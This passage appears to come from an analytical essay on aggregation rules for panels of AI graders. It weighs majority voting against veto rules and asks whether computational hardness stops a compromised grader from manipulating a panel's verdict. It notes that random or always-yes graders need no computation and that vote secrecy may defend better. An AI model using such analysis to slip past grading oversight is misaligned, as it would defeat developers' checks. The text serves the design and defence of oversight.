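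Peer oversight and the replacement test can favour opposite designs. Suppose three graders vote in turn and unanimously pass a dangerous output (own example). Under majority voting, changing one vote wouldn't alter the verdict, so the panel passes the replacement test. But no grader could have guaranteed a fail at any point, so none counts as responsible. Under the veto rule, every grader could have blocked the output, so the panel has three-oversight but fails the replacement test. Peer oversight therefore suits a developer who mainly fears wrong passes.

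### Whether hardness protects a panel

The premise-based rule's verdict is easy to compute, but the rule is computationally hard to manipulate, which Endriss and colleagues count as a positive result. An attacker would face a harder problem than the developer. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed this kind of protection for elections. But Endriss and colleagues also cite later work on voting that found NP-hard manipulation problems are often fairly easy to solve in practice.

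Hardness also makes it difficult for a developer to test the panel. A developer who wants a guarantee has to rule out every report on every output, while an attacker needs only one report that works on one useful output and can abandon a slow search, losing only computing time. If the developer's test runs out of time, the developer doesn't know whether the panel is robust. Under the median rule, the developer may have trouble even computing the normal result.

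The argument also assumes that the compromised grader has to search for a report that changes the verdict. A grader that fails at random, or always answers yes, can change a verdict without computing anything. When the verdict requires every criterion, the two reports that matter are already known, so complexity doesn't protect it. An attacker may find it harder to learn how the other graders voted than to compute a report, which would make keeping those votes private a more practical defence than a complicated aggregation rule (own observation).

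Endriss and colleagues leave open whether a jump to a higher complexity class could protect a rule from manipulation when the rule is already hard to compute. Good solvers might compute most results under the median rule but struggle to find manipulations, a problem one complexity level higher. This could happen with large rubrics and complicated constraints, but the complexity classes alone don't show that it does, because they describe only the worst cases as the input grows.

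The worst cases in the hardness proof for bribery are unlike ordinary rubrics. The proof encodes a logical puzzle by adding many copies of otherwise meaningless criteria, and even the smallest puzzle of the required form produces a rubric with 103 questions (own calculation). The proof does not show that the problem is hard for a rubric with twelve criteria, for which a developer can check every possible report.
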